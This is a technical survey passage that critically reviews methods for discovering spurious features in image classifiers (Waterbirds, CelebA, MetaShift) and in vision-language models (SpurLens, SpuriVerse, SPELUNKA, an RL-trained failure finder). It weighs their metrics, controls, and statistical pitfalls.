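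On Waterbirds, the method clearly recovers the background. On CelebA, the flagged concepts are hardly more related to gender than the rest, with a correlation of 0.163 against 0.124. If men and women were equally common, a correlation of 0.163 could mean that a concept was active for 58% of one gender and 42% of the other, and 0.124 could mean 56% and 44%. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.010) but too small to help anyone guess that gender was the annotated attribute. Vitry and colleagues blame the method's small patches, which split gender into separate concepts for the lips, eyes, hairline and hair length.

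### CUBIC and the top-k score

CUBIC inspects a linear classifier trained on CLIP's image embeddings. Let n be the direction at right angles to the boundary between the two classes, with length 1 and pointing towards class 1. To test a concept, CUBIC embeds a general label that fits every image, such as "bird", and then the same label with the concept added, such as "bird, forest". If f turns a text into its embedding, L is the label and C is the concept, the score is

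cos α = n · (f(L & C) − f(L)) / ‖f(L & C) − f(L)‖.

Adding the concept moves "bird" towards class 1 if the score is positive and towards class 0 if it is negative. The concepts are about 160,000 phrases from web image captions, and a language model removes those that describe the class itself.

*CUBIC* compares this score with a measure of how much a concept changes the classifier's accuracy:

Δ = 100 × [(TPR with C − TPR without C) − (TNR with C − TNR without C)] / 2.

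TPR is the share of class 1 images that the classifier labels correctly, and TNR is the corresponding share for class 0. Suppose it recognises 90% of waterbirds on water but 50% on land, and 60% of landbirds on water but 95% on land. The effect of water is then 100 × [0.40 − (−0.35)] / 2 = 37.5.

The paper removed images from Waterbirds to make versions with different numbers of counterexamples, and trained a classifier on each. Across these classifiers, the rank correlation between the score for water and its measured effect was 0.99, so the score can be used to compare how much two classifiers rely on water. Whether the score is near zero is a less reliable guide to whether a classifier uses water at all. Two classifiers trained on balanced data hardly used the background (Δ of about 2 and 3), yet water scored 0.045 and 0.033. Another classifier treated water as evidence for landbirds (Δ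 = −11.4), but its score was −0.002.

Ranking different concepts within one classifier is a harder test, and the one that matters for discovery. Top-k accuracy measures how often the most influential annotated concept is among a method's first k answers. The comparison includes B2T, a keyword method, and DrML, an earlier method that can only test concepts from a prepared list.

| Dataset | Prepared list? | Method | Top 1 | Top 3 | Top 5 |
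|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Yes | DrML | 100% | – | – |
| Waterbirds | Yes | CUBIC | 100% | – | – |
| CelebA | Yes | DrML | 27.2% | 49.4% | 67.0% |
| CelebA | Yes | CUBIC | 31.1% | 57.8% | 73.1% |
| Waterbirds | No | B2T | 33.3% | 54.2% | 62.5% |
| Waterbirds | No | CUBIC | 29.2% | 58.3% | 70.8% |
| CelebA | No | B2T | 4.4% | 9.3% | 14.5% |
| CelebA | No | CUBIC | 21.3% | 32.4% | 37.3% |

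The prepared list for Waterbirds has only two entries, a water background and a forest background, so a top-two score would always be 100%. The top-one score is also a weak test, since a random guess would be right half the time.

Without a prepared list, CUBIC and B2T are practically tied on Waterbirds. The 12 thinned versions of the dataset, with two classes each, give 24 cases, which fits the reported percentages exactly. B2T's first answer was right in 8 cases and CUBIC's in 7. With five answers allowed, B2T was right in 15 and CUBIC in 17. The CelebA comparison is much more informative because it covers more than 4,000 versions, which vary both the class and the spurious attribute. CUBIC is well ahead there, but its first five answers still miss the annotated attribute in over 60% of cases.

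Top-k accuracy also counts any feature other than the labelled one as wrong. If a classifier relied on an unlabelled feature and a method ranked that feature first, the method's top-one score would fall. Top-k accuracy can therefore test whether a method recovers the labelled feature, but not whether it finds new ones.

### New features or new names for the background

Păduraru and colleagues compare the Waterbirds results of four methods. B2T starts from a classifier's mistakes, SpLiCE and Lg audit the dataset, and BEE uses the weights of a linear classifier. Each word is listed under the class it is associated with, so "forest" is under landbirds even though B2T found it in captions of misclassified waterbirds.

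| Method | Landbird | Waterbird |
|---|---|---|
| B2T | forest, woods, tree, branch | ocean, beach, surfer, boat, dock, water, lake |
| SpLiCE | bamboo, perched, rainforest | flying |
| Lg | forest, woods, rainforest, tree branch, tree | beach, lake, water, seagull, pond |
| BEE | forest, bamboo, ground, field, log, grass, tree | swimming, water, lake, flying, boat, lifeguard, pond |

Păduraru and colleagues count a word as new if earlier methods had not identified it. BEE finds many new words by that standard, but "ground", "field" and "grass" are just other ways to describe land. The comparison also omits "bamboo" from B2T's list, although Kim and colleagues had reported it.

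BEE's full list for waterbirds has 21 phrases, and 17 contain "water", "lake", "pond" or "ocean". The other four are "swimming", "boat", "boats" and "lifeguard". Of the 22 phrases for landbirds, 15 mention a forest or bamboo. These lists recover the annotated attribute very well but add little to it.

It is harder to tell whether boats, surfers and lifeguards are spurious features distinct from water. They are separate objects, and a classifier could in principle use a boat as evidence in addition to the water around it. However, they presumably entered Waterbirds with the background scenery, so they appear almost only in images whose background is already labeled "water". CLIP may also place the word "lifeguard" near pictures of water even when no lifeguard is visible. One could separate the effect of a boat from that of water by comparing landbirds on open water with landbirds on water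 with a boat.

The bird's pose is a better candidate for a new feature, because it comes from the original bird photograph rather than the pasted background. SpLiCE lists "flying" for waterbirds and "perched" for landbirds, but it examines only the images, so these words don't show that a classifier uses pose. In BEE's full list, the place seems to matter more than the flight. Every phrase with "flying" also names a place, and "flying over the water" counts towards waterbirds while "flying through a forest" counts towards landbirds.

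Other methods also mostly split the background into finer categories. CUBIC's strongest phrases include "yellow forest", "bamboo forest" and "green canopy" on one side, and "iceberg lake", "cloudy beach" and "presidential yacht" on the other. The gradient method returned a separate concept for autumn leaves in about half of the networks that Vitry and colleagues inspected, and one for coastlines in about a fifth. Both concepts sometimes responded to the bird. The leaf concept included a wing with a leaf-like pattern, and the coast concept often responded to the edge between bird and sea as if it were a shoreline. These concepts are therefore mostly background, but suppressing them could also remove some evidence about the bird.

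Finer names can still be useful, even though they refine a feature that the benchmark's makers already knew about. If a classifier handled landbirds well in broadleaf forest but relied heavily on bamboo, a label that records only "land" would hide the difference. A developer collecting more training images would also learn more from "bamboo forest" than from "land".

### CelebA: hats, dark backgrounds and skin colour

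On CelebA, B2T lists only "man" and "male" for people who are not blond. Lg adds "sunglasses" and "black hair", though black hair is part of what the classifier should recognise. SpLiCE lists first names such as "amy" and "kate", and gives "hairstyles" for both classes.

BEE returns "man" along with "hat", "actor", "person", "dark", "large" and "shirt". "Person" scores 0.125, slightly above "man" at 0.123, even though every picture shows a person. All 20 phrases in the full list score between 0.121 and 0.140, so their order means little, and words such as "large" and "close" are probably noise.

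"Hat" is more plausible. CelebA has labels for 40 attributes, including hats, so it would be easy to compare a classifier's accuracy on blond women with and without hats. The result would need careful interpretation, because a hat can hide the hair, which makes the task harder even for a classifier that looks only at hair.

"Dark" could refer to dark hair that BEE's filter missed. But in some networks the gradient method also found a "not blond" concept that responded to the colour and darkness of the background. Vitry and colleagues report that this concept has a correlation of 0.318 with being male, so it may partly be a proxy for gender. Background darkness is still a reasonable candidate for a spurious feature, since a photographer's choice of backdrop has nothing to do with hair colour.

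The clearest finding that goes beyond the benchmarks' annotations concerns race in CelebA. As they had done for UTKFace, Wang and colleagues trained only a new last layer on their robust ImageNet network, here to tell blond hair from brown. The classifier was 95.3% accurate, but some of its most important features had heatmaps on the face instead of the hair. The images that most activated such a feature appeared to show people of one race, and those that least activated it showed people of another. Wang and colleagues conclude that a model may associate brown skin with brown hair, and would then be likely to fail on blond people with brown skin. They believe they were the first to report this bias in CelebA.

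Race is a new feature because it is distinct from gender, the known spurious feature in CelebA, whereas "pond" is only a more specific name for the known water background in Waterbirds. None of the four word lists for CelebA includes a word for skin or race, possibly because captions seldom describe skin colour, or because the other methods compared blond people with everyone else rather than only with brown-haired people.

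The evidence for the racial bias is sorted images and heatmaps, which show what a feature responds to but not how many errors it causes. A direct test would compare accuracy on blond people with lighter and darker skin, but CelebA has no race labels, so someone would have to add them. A network trained fully on CelebA might also rely less on skin colour.

### Finding unstable concepts on MetaShift

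DISC, the method that Wu and colleagues introduce in *Discover and Cure*, looks for concepts whose usefulness varies from one part of the data to another. The shape of a cat should help to identify cats everywhere, while a bed helps only in the pictures that contain beds. DISC has a discovery stage with four steps:

1. **Build a concept bank.** Wu and colleagues chose 224 concepts in six categories and generated 200 images of each with Stable Diffusion, an image generator. For each concept, they train a simple classifier to separate its images from those of other concepts. The direction that separates them in the network's feature space, vᵢ, represents concept i.
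2. **Divide the data.** They cluster the training images of each class, using the features and predictions of a network with ordinary training. Then they combine one cluster from each class into an "environment", and repeat this until they have used all the clusters.
3. **Measure the pull of each environment.** For environment j, they compute Mⱼ, the gradient of the loss with respect to the last layer's weights. The product vᵢ · Mⱼᵀ gives one number per class, which measures how strongly the images in that environment link the concept to the class.
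4. **Compare environments.** They take the class with the largest total for the concept. The variance of that class's numbers across environments is the concept's sensitivity.

Here is an invented example with three environments:

| Concept | Link to "cat" in each environment | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bed | 0.9, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.127 |
| Pointed ears | 0.5, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.007 |

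The ears have the stronger average link, but the bed has a much higher sensitivity, so DISC would treat the bed as spurious.

In Wu and colleagues' version of MetaShift, where the training cats appear with sofas or beds, DISC's top three concepts for "cat" were "wrinkle", "bed" and "curtain". "Bed" is one of the annotated contexts, curtains often hang near beds, and "wrinkle" could well describe bedding.

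DISC can work here even though the training set has no dogs on beds, because it has cats without beds. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that if every cat were on a bed, nothing in the data could show whether the cat or the bed defined the class. For the same reason, DISC may have trouble with a feature that both cat contexts share. Sofas and beds are both indoors, so "indoors" would vary less between environments than "bed", even if the classifier relied on it more.

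Wu and colleagues also removed the concepts closest to the annotated attribute and ran the method again:

| Class | Removed from the bank | Top three before | Top three after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat (MetaShift) | sofa, bed | wrinkle, bed, curtain | fireplace, bedrooms, paisley |
| Landbird (Waterbirds) | bamboo, forest | bamboo, forests, flowerpot | canopy, ground, plant |

They take this as evidence that DISC still works when the right concept is missing. The test was fairly easy, since "bedrooms" remained in the bank after they removed "bed". The result also shows why users should not take the concept names literally. Landbirds in Waterbirds stand in forests, where flowerpots are unlikely, so "flowerpot" probably ranked high because its images contain leaves. "Paisley" may similarly stand for patterned fabric. DISC can only return the nearest match from its bank of 224 concepts, and people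 also chose which categories to use for each dataset.

### Repair as evidence of discovery

If a method has correctly identified a feature that a classifier relies on, reducing that reliance should improve the classifier's accuracy on images where the feature is misleading. Several papers use this as a test. The test needs a control, because almost any change to a classifier can raise or lower its worst-group accuracy.

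Păduraru and colleagues removed all counterexamples from the training data, such as waterbirds on land, and trained linear classifiers on what remained. For each concept b that a method had found, they added a penalty to the loss:

penalty(b) = (τ² / N) Σₖ [wₖ · M(b) − average over classes]².

Here wₖ is the weight vector of class k, M(b) is the concept's CLIP embedding, N is the number of classes and τ is a fixed scale. If "pond" has a similarity of 0.20 to the "waterbird" weights and 0.10 to the "landbird" weights, each differs from the average of 0.15 by 0.05. The penalty pushes the two similarities together until "pond" no longer favours either class. As a control, the researchers applied the same penalty to randomly chosen phrases that had passed BEE's filter.

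| Training | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 43.2% | 9.6% |
| Group DRO | 38.9% | 8.1% |
| Penalty on random concepts | 46.6% | 9.4% |
| Penalty on Lg's concepts | 50.4% | 8.3% |
| Penalty on BEE's concepts | 57.9% | 10.4% |

Group DRO does not help, because the rare groups it would emphasise are now empty. On Waterbirds, BEE's concepts raised worst-group accuracy by 14.7 points and randomly chosen ones by 3.4. About 11 points of the gain therefore depend on choosing the right concepts, and the rest could come from the penalty itself. The control is probably strict, because the random phrases came from the same 294 candidates as BEE's. BEE had flagged 43 of those, so a random selection would often include one, such as "bamboo forest".

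On CelebA, BEE's concepts improved the result by only 0.8 points, which is within the variation between runs, even though BEE had found the annotated attribute, "man". A failed repair is therefore poor evidence that discovery failed. The word "man" may capture only some of the gender cues the classifier uses, or the penalty may be too weak for a correlation without any counterexamples.

Vitry and colleagues repair a network without training. They subtract the flagged concepts from an image's activations, rescale the result to the activations' original length and run the rest of the network on it. As a control, they subtract the same number of randomly chosen concepts.

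| Dataset | No change | Flagged concepts removed | Random concepts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst group | 45.9 ± 1.5% | 63.8 ± 4.0% | 43.7 ± 8.5% |
| CelebA, worst group | 43.4 ± 2.5% | 53.8 ± 4.1% | 45.4 ± 17.9% |

Removing the concepts the method flagged raised the score by 17.9 points on Waterbirds and 10.4 on CelebA. On Waterbirds, removing random concepts slightly lowered the score, so the improvement must come from which concepts the method chose. On CelebA, the results of removing random concepts varied so much between runs that their range includes the result for the flagged concepts. Some random selections may have worked just as well, so the evidence that the method chose the right concepts there is weak.

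Păduraru and colleagues also added discovered concepts to the text prompts CLIP uses to classify images, such as "a photo of a landbird in the pond". Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 35.2% to 50.3% with BEE's concepts, 48.1% with B2T's or SpLiCE's, and 46.1% with Lg's. This works only if both classes get both kinds of background. When each class got only the concepts that favoured it, accuracy fell to 16.7%, because the prompts reinforced the correlation between class and background. On CelebA, BEE's concepts again made almost no difference (73.1%, against 72.8% without them), and Lg's lowered accuracy to 50.6%.

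DISC's repair blends generated concept images into the training pictures of the other class, for example beds into pictures of dogs. Worst-group accuracy rose from 62.1% to 73.5% on MetaShift and from 63.7% to 88.7% on Waterbirds. Wu and colleagues report that blending in random concepts worked less well. But on Waterbirds they also gave more weight to the rare groups, which requires group labels. That step alone raised worst-group accuracy to 76.2%, so discovery can account for only part of the 25-point gain.

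### Why the worst-group score cannot credit a new feature

All these scores use groups defined by the annotated attribute, so a method that finds only the background in Waterbirds can get the full improvement. Any extra features on its list may have contributed nothing. BEE's penalty covered "lifeguard" and "pond" together, so the rise to 57.9% does not show whether penalizing "lifeguard" helped.

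The score can also stay the same after a successful repair. Suppose half of the waterbirds on land are flying, and a classifier recognises 90% of the flying birds but only 50% of the others, so its accuracy on the group is 70%. If a method discovers that the classifier relies on flight and removes this reliance, accuracy might become 70% for both kinds of bird, which leaves the group's accuracy unchanged.

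Vitry and colleagues argue that their CelebA concepts capture spurious information that only partly coincides with gender, because suppressing them helped even though they correlated only weakly with gender. The patches partly support this, since they show features such as eye make-up and dark backgrounds. But the 10.4-point gain is for a group defined by gender and hair colour, so it may not reflect any benefit of the repair that is unrelated to gender.

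To credit a method with finding a new feature, researchers would have to label that feature in the test images, form new groups with it and measure accuracy before and after the repair. CelebA already has labels for hats, but someone would have to check the 2,897 Waterbirds test images with water backgrounds for boats.

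## Discovering spurious features in models that combine images and language

The classifiers discussed so far choose from a fixed list of classes. A multimodal language model instead takes an image and a question and answers in words, while a retrieval model such as CLIP ranks images by how well they match a phrase. Users can ask about any object, so there are no class weights to inspect and no complete set of labelled mistakes to search. Most discovery methods for these models therefore check whether a candidate feature changes the answers or the ranking.

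### Missing a real object and reporting an absent one

An ImageNet classifier has to assign one of its 1,000 labels to every image, even a photo of an empty bird feeder. A multimodal model can answer "no" when someone asks whether the photo shows a hummingbird. If it answers "yes", it has reported an object that isn't there, which researchers call hallucination.

Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, measure the effect of a feature on both kinds of mistake:

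recognition gap = P(yes | object, feature) − P(yes | object, no feature)

hallucination gap = P(yes | no object, feature) − P(yes | no object, no feature).

For example, Llama 3.2 recognised fire hydrants in 96% of street scenes that contained one, but in only 83% of pictures with hydrants in unusual settings such as warehouses, a recognition gap of 13 points. It also reported hydrants that weren't there seven times as often in street scenes as in random images. A street that leads the model to report an absent hydrant is equivalent to a harmful spurious feature.

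### How SpurLens chooses a feature

SpurLens looks for the feature with the largest gap:

1. **Propose.** GPT-4 lists 32 things that often appear in pictures of the object.
2. **Filter.** GPT-4 answers questions about each candidate, such as whether it is part of the object and whether it can exist without it. Other questions remove candidates that are hard to locate in a picture, such as sunlight, or easy to mistake for the object.
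3. **Rank.** OWLv2, a detector that searches for whatever a phrase names, looks for the candidate in every image. An image's score is the detector's highest confidence, or zero if it finds nothing.
4. **Ask.** The tested model answers three versions of a yes-or-no question about the images with the highest and lowest scores. There are 50 images at each end for ImageNet and 100 for COCO, a collection of everyday scenes.
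5. **Compare.** The gap is the difference between the two shares of "yes" answers. SpurLens reports the candidate with the largest gap.

Hosseini and colleagues say this needs no human supervision, although they reviewed the detector's results by hand for at least one dataset. The method can only test what GPT-4 proposes. When they asked two other language models for candidates, 62% to 69% of the proposals were closely related to one of GPT-4's. They take this as evidence that the choice of model matters little, but about a third of the proposals had no close match.

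The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers with and without the chosen feature, averaged over classes. The ImageNet columns cover the 100 classes in Spurious ImageNet.

| Model | Object present, ImageNet | Object present, COCO | Object absent, ImageNet | Object absent, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 98.4 / 91.7 | 95.3 / 80.1 | 12.1 / 0.5 | 13.5 / 1.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | 97.0 / 83.3 | 96.9 / 86.4 | 18.8 / 1.9 | 6.8 / 0.3 |
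| Llama 3.2 | 90.6 / 72.9 | 95.0 / 80.0 | 9.0 / 0.5 | 18.1 / 3.8 |
| LLaVA 1.6 | 93.0 / 77.3 | 95.6 / 79.6 | 18.4 / 1.0 | 21.8 / 2.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.7 / 83.8 | 88.0 / 67.6 | 5.2 / 0.2 | 11.2 / 1.4 |

Recognition fell by 7 to 20 points when the spurious feature was absent. When it was present, hallucination was about 10 to 26 times as common on ImageNet and about 5 to 23 times as common on COCO. One familiar feature, a feeder, made LLaVA report birds that weren't there, with a gap of 18.3 points.

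### How much of the gap is chance

Choosing the largest of many accuracy gaps exaggerates the feature's effect. Suppose a model recognises an object in 90% of images, whatever else they show. The accuracy gap between two random sets of 50 images has a standard error of 6 percentage points. The largest of 16 such gaps would average nearly 11 points, even though no feature had any effect.

Hosseini and colleagues measured how large a recognition gap chance alone can produce by ranking the images at random 16 times and keeping the largest gap. For the four models they tested this way, these gaps averaged 5.0 to 9.4 points on ImageNet and 8.4 to 10.6 on COCO. Qwen2-VL's gap of 6.7 points on ImageNet is barely larger than the 5.0 expected from chance. GPT-4o-mini's gap of 20.4 points on COCO is well above its random result of 10.6, but only about half of the gap is clearly due to the feature.

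Spurious ImageNet provides a better check on the hallucination results because it already contains photographs of spurious features without the object, and those features were not selected for the models in this test. The models still reported the absent object in 3.2% to 12.5% of the photographs, compared with 0.3% to 2.2% of random ImageNet images. The effect is therefore real, but much weaker than in the classifiers used to build the dataset, at least two of which had misclassified every photograph. Part of the difference may arise because a yes-or-no question lets the model reject the object without naming an alternative.

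People also agreed with the detector about whether the feature was present in 93% of the COCO images they examined and 89% of the ImageNet images. For 20 pairs of object and feature, gaps based on human labels correlated almost perfectly with the original gaps (r = 0.988). The ranking step therefore seems reliable, but images with and without the feature may still differ in other ways. For example, GPT-4o-mini's recognition of cars was 42 points higher with a road in view, but cars in pictures without roads may often be small or partly hidden, which would make them harder for any model to recognise.

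Some hallucinations may also be disagreements about what a word means. "Mustard" raised Llama's reports of absent sandwiches by 67.7 points. Many of these pictures probably showed hot dogs, which COCO lists separately from sandwiches but some people would call sandwiches.

Another experiment made the images more comparable by taking pictures of the object and removing the tokens that covered it. On COCO, three models still reported the object in 35% to 40% of pictures with the strongest spurious feature and 15% to 16% of pictures without that feature. Hosseini and colleagues suggest that these rates are much higher than in ordinary pictures without the object because the altered images are unlike anything the models have seen, but the images also still contain everything that usually surrounds the object.

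### What the older benchmarks show about these models

Hosseini and colleagues also used the hand-built benchmarks. On CelebA, Qwen2-VL correctly classified 96.6% of blond men, the group on which ordinary classifiers do worst. Its lowest accuracy was 74.8%, on women who were not blond. This is partly due to the labels, since hair colour in many of the disputed photographs is unclear even to people.

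The models did worse on Waterbirds. When the question defined "waterbird", Qwen2-VL correctly classified 96.0% of landbirds on land but only 64.0% of landbirds on water. LLaVA recognised 59.3% of waterbirds on water and 13.2% on land. Hosseini and colleagues interpret these gaps as a sign of spurious correlations, but warn that the pasted images may confuse the models for other reasons. The models were not trained on the Waterbirds training set, so any reliance on backgrounds must come from their earlier training.

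### SpuriVerse: building a benchmark from wrong answers

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, start from questions that a model gets wrong. They built their benchmark, SpuriVerse, in five steps:

1. **Collect errors.** GPT-4o answered 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images from four existing benchmarks and got 11,225 wrong.
2. **Propose features.** GPT-4o looked at each error and named two features that might have misled it. This left 1,717 questions.
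3. **Check by hand.** People decided whether a spurious feature could explain the error and corrected the description, which left 194 questions.
4. **Generate pairs.** For each question, GPT-4o described two scenes with the same correct answer, one with the feature and one without. Stable Diffusion made ten images of each, and people checked that they matched the descriptions.
5. **Test the feature.** GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-VL-Max answered the question for all 20 images. The question stayed if the feature lowered the accuracy of at least one model by 30 points or more.

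In one example, a person holds an umbrella in sunshine, and the umbrella may lead a model to answer that it is raining. The generated images would show sunny scenes with and without an umbrella.

The final set has 1,364 items, made up of 124 original questions and, for each, ten generated images that contain the feature. The human check in step 3 was important because GPT-4o's published prompt for step 2 includes the claim that the error is "most likely due to spurious correlation". Two members of the team did the check, and other people might have judged some cases differently.

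The last test is also fairly easy to pass by chance. With ten images of each kind, a model that answers correctly half the time, whether or not the feature is present, would still score at least 30 points lower on the images with the feature about 13% of the time. If the three models' errors were independent, at least one would pass about a third of the time. Since 124 of the 194 questions passed, chance cannot explain most of them, but some of the 124 features may have no real effect.

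SpuriVerse is partly a discovery method, because it used GPT-4o's mistakes to find features, such as umbrellas and ski poles, instead of choosing them in advance. After confirming the features, it provided a fixed set of questions and images so that others could compare models, as with Waterbirds. It covers 124 features, compared with one in Waterbirds, but it can only include features that caused GPT-4o to make a mistake on the source questions.

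It also uses "spurious" more broadly than most of the work on classifiers. In 37.1% of cases, the most prominent thing in the picture distracts the model, and in some others the model confuses similar things that don't usually appear together, such as a mannequin and a person. The 33.1% of cases involving objects that commonly occur together are closer to the example of the feeder and the hummingbird.

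### Why the SpuriVerse scores need care

Yang, Lee and colleagues tested 15 models. The table gives the accuracy of seven, in per cent.

| Model | Original questions | Generated images with the feature | Random questions from the same sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 37.9 | 42.6 | 73.1 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 37.1 | 42.9 | 78.8 |
| o4-mini | 33.1 | 51.5 | 82.0 |
| o3 | 29.0 | 50.0 | 85.5 |
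| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4 | 37.4 | 78.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20.2 | 34.6 | 80.6 |
| GPT-4o | 15.3 | 47.0 | 82.7 |
| Random guessing | 40.7 | 40.7 | 40.7 |

All 15 models did worse than random guessing on the original questions. For GPT-4o this is inevitable, because the set consists of questions it had already got wrong. The other models' low scores are more informative, since they suggest that different models tend to choose the same wrong answers. However, the comparison with random questions mixes the effect of the feature with the difficulty of the question. Scores on the generated images without the feature would be a better control, because the question and the correct answer are the same.

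The position of the answers is another problem. *Unbiased Visual Reasoning with Controlled Visual Inputs* (2025) reports that option B is correct in more than 60% of SpuriVerse questions. A program that always answered "B" would beat every model in the table, so the paper shuffles the options.

This imbalance could also affect a promising result on making models rely less on spurious features. Yang, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on generated images for some of the features, then tested it on original questions about others. Accuracy on those questions rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, which they interpret as the model learning to ignore shortcuts in general, but accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81.2% to 67.2%. If the answer options kept their original order, a learned preference for "B" could have contributed to both changes.

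Prompting GPT-4o to describe possible spurious features and then answer without using them raised its accuracy on the original questions from 16.1% to 41.9%, with no further training. But in SpurLens, warning models about the strongest spurious feature did not remove the gaps.

### Evidence from newer models

The SpuriVerse scores date from spring 2025, so they are a poor guide to the models of late 2026. The revised SpurLens results cover some newer models. Qwen3.5, from February 2026, had a larger recognition gap than Qwen2-VL on ImageNet but a smaller one on COCO. SpurLens also tested GPT-5.5 on 15 ImageNet classes with strong spurious features. The model recognised gymnasts' horizontal bars 22.7 percentage points more often when a foam pit was in view, although a gap for a single class is especially sensitive to chance.

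Newer models are not always less affected. *Causal-HalBench* (2025) found that models such as Qwen2.5-VL can be markedly more susceptible than older ones, and attributed this to larger training sets. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) tested 194 models from 16 families and found that the size and curation of the training data were more reliable predictors of robustness. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) found that models also often report an essential part of an object as visible after that part has been removed.

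Some false reports come from something other than the picture. The Decoder describes a Stanford study in which models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro kept 70% to 80% of their benchmark performance without receiving an image, and described visual details that did not exist. Discovery methods for these models therefore need to check whether the wording of a question is enough to produce the answer.

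### Retrieval: looking for associations without wrong answers

If someone searches a photo collection for "expensive", there is no correct ranking, so a search for mistakes has nothing to work with. Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, a paper from October 2026, instead look for things that are unusually common or rare near the top of the ranking:

1. A captioning model describes every image in a collection, such as photographs of faces.
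2. A language model extracts the objects and descriptions, or entities, from each caption. A clustering program merges different names for the same thing, such as "TV" and "television".
3. The retrieval model ranks the images for a query, such as "person".
4. For each entity, SPELUNKA subtracts its share of captions in the whole collection from its share among the top-ranked images.

If "smiling" appears in 52% of the top captions and 31% of all captions, the difference is 0.21. To test whether such a difference could be due to chance, Parent and colleagues draw 1,000 new samples from the dataset, allowing images to repeat, and recalculate the difference each time. They report an entity if the middle 95% of these results excludes zero, and usually also require a difference of at least 0.05. With hundreds of entities tested, some would still pass by chance.

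They tested the method on a planted feature by turning half of the photographs of televisions grey and searching for "expensive" with a CLIP model. None of the top 20 images was grey, and SPELUNKA identified "black-and-white" as the entity with the largest difference. If colour had no effect on the ranking, a result that extreme would occur about once in a million searches.

The test on Waterbirds is weaker. SPELUNKA extracted "water", "ocean", "trees" and "forest" from the captions, which confirms only that the captions mention the backgrounds, not that a retrieval model relies on them.

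Parent and colleagues also tested how well the entities predict which images a CLIP model ranks in its top 5%. With 16 entities, the average AUC over six queries was 0.93, compared with 0.79 for a clustering method adapted from Domino. But an entity can predict the ranking without being spurious. For example, "necklace" might be a good predictor for "jewelry", but it is a core feature.

### What happens when the captions are wrong

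Captions miss some things and invent others. Let α be the chance that a caption mentions an entity that is present, and β the chance that it mentions one that is absent. If the true share is p, the expected share in the captions is β + (α − β)p. Subtracting the two shares removes the first β:

observed difference = (α − β) × true difference.

Suppose the captioner mentions a smile in 80% of the images that show one (its hit rate) and in 10% of those that don't (its false-alarm rate). Suppose also that people are smiling in 60% of the top images and 30% of the whole collection. The captions would then mention smiles in 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.60 = 52% of the top images and 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.30 = 31% of the collection. The measured difference is 21 percentage points, compared with a true difference of 30. It has the same sign as the true difference whenever the hit rate is higher than the false-alarm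 rate.

This calculation assumes that the captioner is equally accurate on both sets of images, which may not be true. A retrieval model might rank clear, close-up faces higher, where smiles are easier to see. Suppose the hit rate is 80% in the top images and 60% in the whole collection, with the false alarm rate still at 10%.

| True share, top images | True share, whole collection | True difference | Observed difference |
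|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.10 |
| 45% | 50% | −0.05 | 0.065 |

In the second row, SPELUNKA would find an association that doesn't exist, and in the third, it would get the sign wrong. Resampling the images would not correct this, because the same error would occur in each sample.

Parent and colleagues report similar results with three captioning models, and the captions for jewellery photographs closely matched the known types. These results are reassuring, but they do not directly test the assumption. A direct test would require people to label an entity such as "smiling" in the top images and the rest, then compare the captioner's error rates in the two groups.

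### Do the associations hold on another dataset?

Parent and colleagues searched two collections of faces, FairFace and UTKFace, for "person". They compared 15 associations that were significant on FairFace and whose entities also appeared in UTKFace. Each association pairs an entity with a model, and the 15 pairs include 12 different entities. Fourteen associations kept their sign. The exception was "smiling" in one CLIP model, which changed from −0.087 to 0.020.

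The largest association was in AIMv2, an image model from Apple. "Asian woman" was 18.7 points more common in its top results than in FairFace as a whole, and the gap was 16.8 points on UTKFace. Other associations almost disappeared on UTKFace. For another CLIP model, the gap for "shirt" fell from 6.1 points to 0.4.

The agreement suggests that most of these associations come from the models and not from peculiarities of FairFace. It is weaker evidence against caption errors, since a captioner that detects smiles more easily in close-up faces would probably do so in both collections.

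### Training a model to find failures

SpurLens, SpuriVerse and SPELUNKA search existing images with fixed procedures. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL* (Jain, Yang and colleagues, April 2026) instead trains a model to generate questions that another model gets wrong. It uses reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward. A third model, the verifier, checks whether each question is valid and whether the answer is correct.

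The questioner earns a reward when a valid question gets a wrong answer, and a penalty when the question is invalid. The reward includes one bonus for questions that differ from earlier successful ones about the same image, and another for uncommon opening words. For example, the second bonus is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2 for an opening used four times before and 0.01 for one used 99 times. With both bonuses removed, the failure rate rose to 66.7%, but the questioner kept reusing a few templates, such as "How many".

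With both bonuses, the tested model answered 47.6% of valid questions incorrectly, compared with 39.9% for the best method that did not use reinforcement learning. The questions required 126 distinct skills, such as reading signs or comparing parts, while those from the untrained questioner required 109. These are counts of skills, not of separate failures.

The tested models were small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the failure rate fell to 29.4% for the largest when the questioner's size was unchanged. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged the final results, and people agreed with it on 75% of the answers they checked. The questions also became longer and more complicated during training, which could make both the answers and the judgements less reliable.

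Most importantly, the method finds failures of any kind, not only those caused by spurious features. A model may misread a traffic sign because of poor visual recognition, without relying on anything else in the picture. To find spurious features, researchers would need to add a test like SpuriVerse's, in which they change a suspected feature while keeping the correct answer the same. The trained questioner could supply such a test with errors tailored to the model, whereas SpuriVerse had to rely on GPT-4o's mistakes on existing questions.

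## How often discovery methods miss features or mislead their users

A discovery method that returns "bamboo" for Waterbirds has found the feature the benchmark's makers planted, but this result doesn't show what else the method missed. Counting misses would require a complete list of the classifier's real failures. So would counting false finds, because a proposal that matches no known failure may be a real one that nobody has recorded. Plumb and colleagues point out that nobody can make such a list for ordinary photographs, since it would mean checking the classifier on every describable subset of the images.

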